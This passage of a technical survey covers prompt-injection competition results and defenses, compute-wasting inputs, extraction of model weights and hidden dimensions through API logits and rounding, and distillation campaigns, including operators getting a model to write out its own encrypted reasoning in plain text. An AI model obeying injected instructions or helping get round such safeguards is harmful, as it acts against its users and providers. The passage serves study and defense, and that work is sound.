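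About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate was lowest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that call tools such as shopping or banking functions (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

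Dziemian and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more.

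These rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer exchange. Participants also chose which models to attack and when to submit an attempt for judging, and any attempt they didn't submit counted as a failure.

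### Transfer between language models

An attacker may be able to prepare an injection on one language model and use it on another. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on an easily attacked open-weight model can therefore expect little success against a well-defended one, but can probably reuse an attack that works on the well-defended model against many others. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

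These results probably overstate transfer somewhat, since participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next. Attacks also didn't always work a second time on the same model.

### Repeated attempts and stronger attackers

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The first-attempt rate was about nine times the same model's rate in the competition,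 where many of the attackers were less skilled.

Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic's card reports results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they transferred well. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% when the attacker had 15. With 15 attempts, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

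Known attacks become less informative as they age. After the release of the earlier Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that model's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card reports a failure rate of 4.8% for it on a version of the benchmark with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios.

A better test uses an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach based on what works. Gray Swan's tool Shade does this automatically. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the coding tests. The table shows Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, with and without its safeguards against injection.

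| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
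| Web browsing, fixed attacks written against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The success rate rose sixfold from the first row to the second, and only the attacker changed. An injection rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger version of Shade unrealistically generous to the attacker, since real attackers can't normally practise on the exact task they will face and would risk detection by trying 200 times. That seems fair for a stranger attacking a private company's agent, but less convincing for a popular product that attackers can buy and practise on at home.

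The coding results also show how one safeguard can undermine another. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the stronger coding test, that model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through it. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the rest, because the filter may have diverted the most forceful attacks. Still, a user's exposure can depend on a model they didn't choose. VentureBeat, a technology news site, had already reported a success rate of 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in a Shade coding test, which safeguards cut to 2.09%.

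### Filters, tool limits and separation

An input filter checks for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic's filters, called probes, check tool results. Against the stronger Shade attacker, probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell only from 38 to 36. Probes therefore make attacks slower and easier to notice, but do little to stop someone who can try 200 times.

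Published defenses have often performed poorly once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injections. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers proposing these defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Croce and Hein had found the same problem with image classifiers, where defenders had also tested against attacks not adapted to the defense.

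Another approach is to limit what the model can do after an injection fools it. A developer can give the model only the tools it needs for a task, or require the user to approve payments. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, and the combination produced the zero in the last row of the table. That test used a fixed set of attacks that predated the defense, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

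Such limits fail when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. In one competition scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make it mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so restricting its tools would not have prevented this.

A developer can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a design called CaMeL, in which one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and web pages. Ordinary software then runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send a private document to an address from an untrusted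 email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

This kind of separation seems the most dependable of these defenses because it doesn't rely on a model to detect an attack. It works less well for open-ended tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do next. It also can't stop a false statement in a document from misleading the model. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month and advised organizations to focus on limiting the damage.

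### Inputs that consume computation

Some attackers only want to increase the computation a model does, regardless of what it answers. Because a language model needs a forward pass for each token it writes, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes about 50 times as many passes as one of 100. Long inputs and answers also fill the KV cache, which leaves less memory for other customers' requests.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that maximized a network's energy use. The inputs they found raised it by a factor of 10 to 200, with the largest increases in language models. Models that reason at length before answering are a natural target for this kind of attack. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, made such models do a great deal of unnecessary reasoning by placing text in documents the models would look up. The models still gave suitable answers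 but took up to 46 times as long, so a user might notice only the delay.

Researchers have studied this threat much less than injection. Of the 120 studies of hosted language models that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44% dealt mainly with whether models behave as they should. Only 13% dealt with availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers receive the service they pay for. Their sample left out many studies of model behaviour, so the real imbalance may be larger.

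Providers can limit the damage by capping the length of answers and the number of requests per customer, although a tight cap also cuts off legitimate long tasks. A cap on requests doesn't protect a customer from a document that a stranger wrote. If the online shop's chatbot reads such a document, the shop pays for the extra tokens. The provider may earn more from those tokens, so it has less reason to prevent this attack than one that slows its service for everyone.

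## Recovering weights and architecture from a model's outputs

An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs can recover nearly all the weights of small, simple networks. The attacks published so far on large language models recover at most one layer, along with rough facts about the model's size.

These attacks attempt exact extraction, which means recovering a network's weights or other weights that compute the same function. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Queries cannot distinguish such networks, so an attacker can at best recover one that is functionally equivalent to the target. In a ReLU network, the attacker cannot determine the scale of each unit, because of the rescaling rule described earlier. The order of units in a layer is also undetermined, because swapping two units together with their connections does not change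 the function.

An attacker who sees only labels faces more ambiguity, because doubling all the logits, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which class scores highest. Researchers therefore usually measure success by how often the copy and the original give the same label, a rate that depends on which inputs they test.

### Linear regions and their borders

A ReLU unit is on when the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The constants count as weights. The points where units switch on or off divide the space of possible inputs into the linear regions mentioned earlier. The network's output changes at a steady rate within each region, and that rate changes only at the borders, where a single unit switches on or off.

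Suppose a network has a single unit:

h = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

y = 3h

An attacker who doesn't know these numbers sets x₂ to 0 and tries a few values of x₁. Near x₁ = 0, the output stays at 0. Near x₁ = 6, the output is 6 and rises three times as fast as x₁. The two straight lines meet at x₁ = 4, so the unit must switch on there. With x₂ set to 1, the same procedure puts the switch at x₁ = 2. The border passes through (4, 0) and (2, 1), so it is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. This equation gives the attacker the unit's weights up to a common factor, and the slope of 3 then gives a matching output weight.

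With more units, the attacker can no longer tell from a bend on which side of the border the unit is active. If the slope changes from 5 to 8, a unit may have switched on and added 3, or a unit with the opposite weights may have switched off and stopped subtracting 3. The attacker therefore knows each unit's weights only up to a sign, and a layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of signs, or about 18 billion billion.

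Later layers are harder to recover because their units' borders bend wherever they cross an earlier border, whereas first-layer borders run straight through the input space. The attacker gets around this by recovering the layers in order. Once they know the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the rest of the network. The second layer's borders are straight in this new input space, so the same method applies again.

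### From logits to labels

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the history of these attacks, which cryptographers have developed over several years. The table lists the main steps by the cryptography conference where each appeared. "Polynomial" means that the work an attack requires grows like a fixed power of the network's size, and "exponential" means that it multiplies with each addition to the network.

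| Conference | What the attacker sees | What the attack achieved | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto 2020 | Logits | Weights up to sign, with polynomially many queries | Exponential time to find the signs |
| Eurocrypt 2024 | Logits | Signs in polynomial time | No complete extraction of deep trained networks |
| Asiacrypt 2024 | Labels | First attack from labels alone | Exponential time, and only some networks |
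| Eurocrypt 2025 | Labels | Polynomial time in theory | Tests on trained networks used their internal values |
| Eurocrypt 2026 | Logits | Complete extraction of deep trained networks | Needs logits |

Most classifiers show their users only a label, so an attacker can't measure slopes. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the label flips, by repeatedly halving the distance between an input labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". This surface is flat inside each linear region and bends where a unit switches. The attacker follows the surface, recording each bend and measuring the surface's direction on either side of it. With enough bends from the same unit, the attacker can work out that unit's border, and so its weights up to sign.

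Sorting the bends by unit takes a lot of computing. The Eurocrypt 2025 researchers left this step out of their demonstration and estimated that a simple version would take weeks. Chen and colleagues found a faster test for whether two bends belong together. It sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone, which took about 13 hours and two billion queries. But in a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 64 units, they recovered only the first two layers and 26 units of the third.

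### Units that almost never switch

The claim of polynomial time assumes that an attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this is often false. In accurate trained networks, they found units that did not switch state during a very large number of queries. In deeper layers, the number of queries needed to make certain units switch grew exponentially.

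An attacker can ignore a unit that is always off, since it never affects the output. A unit that is always on does affect the output, but it produces no bend that the attacker could use to find its weights. If the attacker leaves this unit out, they will recover every later layer incorrectly.

Cross-layer extraction handles ReLU units that are almost always on. While such a unit is on, it passes its sum to the next layer unchanged. Suppose it computes 2x + 1 and a unit in the next layer multiplies the result by 3, so the second unit receives 6x + 3. The attacker can recover the 6 and the 3 from the border where the second unit switches on or off, but not how they split between the two layers. These combined numbers are enough to reproduce the network's output as long as the first unit stays on, which it does for all but extremely rare inputs.

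An attacker can copy such a network without recovering the exact weights of these units, and the copy will almost always behave the same way. The objection therefore holds for the attack as first described, but it doesn't show that such networks are safe.

### A complete extraction from labels

Finding the signs remained difficult in practice. The Eurocrypt 2025 method finds a unit's sign by following the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and checking which direction reaches a switch in a later layer sooner. It needs 100 to 1,000 bends per unit, and small measurement errors can make its answer wrong. An updated version of the paper demonstrates a full attack without internal access, but on an artificial network whose weights the researchers chose to make the signs easy to find.

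In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) find the signs without further queries. A unit's weights affect the direction of the decision boundary only on the side of a bend where the unit is active. Over many bends, the boundary therefore lines up with or against those weights more strongly on that side than on the other. With 50 bends per unit and otherwise perfect information, they found 506 of 510 signs by comparing the two sides in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, while the older method found 337.

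The whole attack was then tested on four smaller networks, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units and trained to recognize handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. It recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. The test inputs were random noise rather than pictures, so these figures don't directly show how often the labels would match in normal use.

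The attack relies on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many units are in each.
- The attacker can send any list of real numbers as an input, including lists that no image file could contain.
- The service computes with high numerical precision.
- All the layers are fully connected, and the hidden ones use ReLU.

Many real services would break at least one of these conditions. An ordinary image file has a limited number of brightness levels, which makes it hard to place a query very close to a border. Large models often run at 8-bit or 16-bit precision, and the rounding would blur the bends.

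The attack also needs many queries for such small networks. It used about 5 billion for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The larger networks have about 14,000 weights, so they required roughly 7.5 million queries per weight. At 1,000 queries a second, that extraction would take more than three years. Nearly all of the queries are used to collect bends, which Ito and colleagues name as the step to improve.

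Language models are a poor target for this approach. Their token inputs and imprecise outputs are obstacles, and most also use activation functions without ReLU's sharp bends, as well as attention and normalization layers that the attacks can't handle. They can, however, be attacked through a different weakness in their last layer.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's last layer multiplies the matrix **W** by the hidden state *h*, a short list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The result is a much longer list of logits, but it can't contain more independent information than *h*. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

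Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Each logit is the sum of the products of a row's numbers with those of the hidden state. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, 1) |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two, which an attacker can see without knowing the hidden states. Every list this model can produce is a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. The attacker will find only two independent lists no matter how many prompts they send, and can infer from this that the hidden dimension is 2.

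If the hidden dimension is *d*, the logits always lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of the much larger space of possible logit lists. Publishing probabilities instead of logits doesn't prevent the attack. The logarithm of each probability is its logit minus a number shared by every token in the list, and subtracting that number adds at most one dimension.

The measured values contain rounding errors, so lists that should be linearly dependent are never exactly so. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and estimate the hidden dimension from where these values suddenly drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of the specified 768,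 because the model used only 757 dimensions.

The same lists also reveal most of what there is to know about **W**. Writing the first two lists in the table side by side gives a matrix with rows (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 0). This matrix is **W** multiplied by a small matrix **G**, whose columns are the two secret hidden states. The attacker can't work out **G** from outputs, because a model with the matrix **WG** and hidden states altered to match would produce the same logits. **G** is the linear transformation that the attack on OpenAI's models left undetermined.

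An attacker who knows which outputs are possible needs fewer API calls to obtain further outputs. If a new answer from the toy model begins with logits 2 and 3, the other two must be 5 and 1. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates that for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this shortcut cuts the API calls needed for one full list of logits from about 20,000 to 800. The attacker first has to collect thousands of full lists, but only once.

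### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had to work without full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, and it let users set a "logit bias", a number added to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use this setting to encourage or forbid certain words.

The two features together were enough to rebuild the lists of logits. Adding a large bias to an unlikely token moves it into the top five, so an attacker can see its log-probability alongside that of the token that was previously most likely. The difference between the two log-probabilities, minus the bias, is the difference between the original logits. In the toy model's third answer, a bias of 10 would raise the last token's logit from 1 to 11, while the third token's stays at 5. The difference is 6, and subtracting the bias gives −4, which matches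 the original logits of 1 and 5. Repeating this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives every logit up to a shared constant.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers applied the method to five of its models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovering the last layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the full last layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, published their own estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension.

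In LLaMA 7B, **W** has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, about 2% of the weights. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but the extraction mattered because nobody had extracted exact information about the weights of a deployed language model before.

Finlayson and colleagues see some benefit for customers. Each model has a different range of outputs, which can serve as its signature. A customer could use this signature to check which model a service is running or to detect an unannounced update.

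### Limits on logits

OpenAI and Google responded with defenses like those the researchers had suggested. The attack was about ten times cheaper when it combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, so an API can raise the attack's cost by offering only one of them. An API could also replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but also prevent other uses of the bias.

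If an API hides log-probabilities but still lets users set biases, an attacker can recover the logits by raising a token's bias until the model outputs that token. In the toy model's third answer, the last token replaces the third as the output once its bias passes 4, so its logit is 4 lower than the third token's. The best version of this search in the 2024 paper averaged 3.7 queries per logit.

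*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the chosen token's log-probability and no longer accept a logit bias. Some APIs still return more, as described earlier. The paper's attack, NightVision, assumes the stricter interface.

NightVision relies on the model sampling its tokens at random. An attacker who sends the same prompt many times gets back different tokens, each with its log-probability. The attacker does this for thousands of prompts chosen to make the model's predictions as spread out as possible, then drops some prompts and keeps a set of tokens that appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. This gives a complete table of log-probabilities, whose singular values indicate the hidden dimension, as in the earlier attacks. The attack needs so many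 samples because the number of tokens in the set must exceed the hidden dimension.

Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. Twelve estimates were within 10% of the true value, and four of those were exact. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. In a comparison limited to larger models, the average error was about 40%, and some estimates were off by 49% to 64%. For a true hidden dimension of 4,096, an estimate 40% too low would be about 2,500. One likely reason for these larger errors is that the attack stopped before it had collected enough tokens.

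For models with billions of parameters, NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, estimating one feature of the architecture would cost over $200,000. To come within 30% of the correct hidden dimension, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have. The API restrictions therefore made the attack much more expensive and less accurate, but did not rule it out.

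### Estimating depth from response times

NightVision also estimates how many layers a model has, by timing it. The attacker sends long prompts and asks for very short answers, so that the model spends most of its time reading. In a standard language model, attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so for long texts the work grows with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time *T* as

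*T* ≈ *β* × *L* × *ℓ*² × *d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* the length of the prompt and *d* the hidden dimension. They find the constants *α* and *β* by timing open models whose sizes are public. They can then solve the equation for *L*, and estimate the total number of parameters by assuming that the target is built like Meta's Llama models.

Errors carry over from one step to the next. If the estimate of *d* is 23% too high, the estimate of *L* is about 19% too low even when the timing is perfect. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error was around 50% for both the number of layers and the parameter count, even with the correct *d*. For smaller models it was often above 100%.

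These tests used servers that the researchers controlled. On a commercial service, unknown hardware and other customers' requests in the queue would add errors. One model family, Qwen 3.5, also needed a different value of *β* from the others, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance that the target was an exception. But the timing step takes only about 10 million tokens, so even a crude estimate of a model's size might be worth the price to a competitor.

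Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li (2026) that estimates a model's parameter count from its text output alone. The method uses questions about obscure facts that a model can answer only from memory, on the principle that larger models memorize more of these facts. No restriction on logits would prevent this.

### A leak through rounding

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so outputs computed without rounding can't reveal that number. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding on real computers can reveal it.

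A computer stores a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers have wider gaps between them than small ones. Imagine one that keeps three decimal digits. It can store 9.04, but it rounds 10.04 to 10.0. Now compare two models, one with logits of 9 and 7 for two tokens and the other with 8 and 6. Their probabilities are identical. Suppose the attacker adds a bias of 1 to the first token and 3.04 to the second:

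| Original logits | After the bias, exactly | After rounding | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 10 and 10.04 | 10.0 and 10.0 | First, if it wins ties |
| 8 and 6 | 9 and 9.04 | 9.00 and 9.04 | Second |

The choice of token shows which model is running. Hardware stores logits as binary floating-point numbers, and the gap between adjacent representable values doubles at each power of two. Chen and Gong can recover two original logits exactly by choosing biases that push the logits across a power of two. This takes at most 52 one-token responses and no log-probabilities, assuming the attacker already knows roughly how large the logits are.

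A version that searches for the right range averaged about 119 API calls. It succeeded on all 128 test prompts with each of three common serving programs running the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. In a separate test, the researchers extracted the complete last layer of a model with only 260,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 512 tokens, again up to the unknown matrix **G**.

The attack needs a logit bias, a service that always picks the highest-scoring token, and logits that stay the same from one query to the next. Chen and Gong found that changing how many requests the server processed together shifted the logits slightly, so a busy public service might be a much harder target than their own servers. The leak also adds little to the earlier attacks, since it supplies only the one shared number per answer that those attacks couldn't recover.

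The serving software can fix this with little extra computation by subtracting the highest logit from all the logits before it adds the bias, which removes the number they all share before rounding. In tests, this removed all the differences the attack had relied on and didn't change the model's choice under any of 9,216 random biases.

### Adding noise to the logits

A provider that wants to keep returning log-probabilities can alter them to hide the hidden dimension. This is harder than it seems. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, went through several kinds of noise that fail:

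| Change to the logits | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| New random noise for each query | The attacker repeats the query and averages the results |
| The same noise for every prompt | It adds at most one dimension |
| Noise that depends on the last few tokens | The attacker ends every prompt with the same tokens |
| Random noise sorted into the same order as the logits | The order alone reveals the hidden dimension |

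One defense adds noise to the model's logits, using a secret key to compute the noise from the model's hidden state. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by averaging repeated queries, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider passes the logits through a function that stretches the gaps between the high scores, which makes the noise less likely to change which token scores highest.

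On Mistral-7B, an open model, this version withstood every attack the researchers tried. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.8% to 56.6%. Adding noise without the stretching step lowered accuracy to between 44.8% and 55.3%, depending on the noise's strength and type.

The noise reduced accuracy only slightly and mostly left the top tokens unchanged, but it moved the probabilities far from their original values. Customers who ask for log-probabilities often want to know how confident the model is, and the altered values would mislead them. Only the people who designed the noise have tested it. For a provider worried mainly about its last layer, removing the logit bias seems the better choice.

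### Why the rest of a language model stays hidden

None of these methods recovers a whole production language model. The last layer is easier to recover than the others because it is linear and its output is almost directly visible. To recover the layer before it, an attacker would have to work back through nonlinear steps, knowing the hidden states only up to the unknown matrix **G**. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this. Chen and Gong's October 2026 attack also does not go beyond the last layer.

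Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which may help an attacker find the matrix **G**. Of all the matrices that fit the outputs, perhaps only one consists entirely of values that can be stored this way. Finding it is a type of integer problem that is hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

Attackers trying to recover a large model's weights are limited more by a lack of method than by a lack of information. LLaMA 7B has about 6.7 billion weights, or 107 billion bits at 16 bits each. A single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so an attacker who sees one token per query would need at least 7 billion queries to determine arbitrary weights. This is a minimum, not an estimate for a real attack, but it is fewer queries than the label-only attack used on a network with 14,000 weights. A provider therefore can't assume that its model is safe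 just because it is large.

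## Copying a model's behaviour from its answers

A company can match a rival's model without access to its weights by sending it many inputs, collecting the answers and training its own network on the pairs. Researchers call this method distillation, the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation is an attack when the teacher's owner has forbidden it.

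Training works as in the earlier three-weight example, but with the teacher's answer as the target. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. Training changes only the student's weights, which need not resemble the teacher's, and the student can have a different size and architecture.

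### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two goals for a copy, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, while fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 test questions, and two attackers have each trained a copy:

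| | Right answers (accuracy) | Same answer as the original (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 92 | 86 |
| Copy B | 88 | 97 |

Suppose two copies are made of a model that gets ten test questions wrong. Copy A corrects eight of those mistakes but makes six new ones, while copy B gives the same wrong answer as the original on nine of the ten. A commercial rival would prefer copy A, which makes fewer mistakes overall. An attacker who wants a surrogate for preparing adversarial examples would prefer copy B, because an input that fools it is more likely to fool the original too.

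### Why some answers teach more than others

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that attackers can copy a model using the probabilities it returns. The targets included simple models hosted by Amazon and BigML. Logistic regression, one common type, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can recover the total by computing ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and 21 well-chosen queries are enough to copy a model with 20 weights and a constant. Attacks that used only the predicted labels needed many more queries.

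Large networks don't reduce to a few equations, but a student model still learns more from probabilities than from a single sampled answer. Suppose a language model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the API returns these probabilities, the attacker can train the student on all three after one query. If it returns only one sampled token, the attacker would have to repeat the query about 2,100 times to estimate the 0.7 with a standard error of one percentage point.

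Written reasoning also helps the student by showing how to reach an answer. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a plane has 12 rows of eight seats and passengers may use only three quarters of each row, so 24 seats stay empty. A student that sees only "24" might learn to double the number of rows, which would fail on a plane with four seats per row. A written solution shows that the plane has 96 seats, that passengers may use 72 and that 24 remain. It also gives the student many more tokens to train on.

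Providers have responded by withholding some of this reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with summaries.

A rival can also get useful data without imitating answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to invent training tasks, remove errors from data and grade their own model's attempts. When grading, the stronger model may return only a score, but the weaker model can still learn which of its strategies worked.

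### The campaigns that providers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Most of the traffic concerned coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

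Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much larger counts and named more companies:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
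| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These totals count exchanges, which may not all have become training examples. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. An earlier count for Alibaba, of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, overlaps with the September figure, so the two can't be added together.

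Google has described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. According to CNAS, it did not name the actors.

OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had stopped a campaign to extract "protected reasoning", its term for the record a model keeps while working through a task. The service gave users an encrypted copy of this reasoning, which the model itself could read. The operators moved the encrypted text into a new conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text, as Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators neither broke its encryption nor got into stored conversations. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same method on Claude.

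On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. A limit on requests per account would not have stopped this.

### How well the evidence supports the accusations

Anthropic and OpenAI can see every request and answer on their own services, as well as the account, payment method and network address used. They have to infer who was behind the account and what that person did with the answers.

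In its February post, Anthropic gives its evidence for each inference. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns, and Anthropic says request metadata led it to specific researchers. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its product plans. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

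The September report also says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider can't normally see a rival's training runs, but it might learn about them from the rival's requests. Anthropic says, for example, that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training.

OpenAI's attribution is harder to assess. The company says that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it is unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to provide any, citing security.

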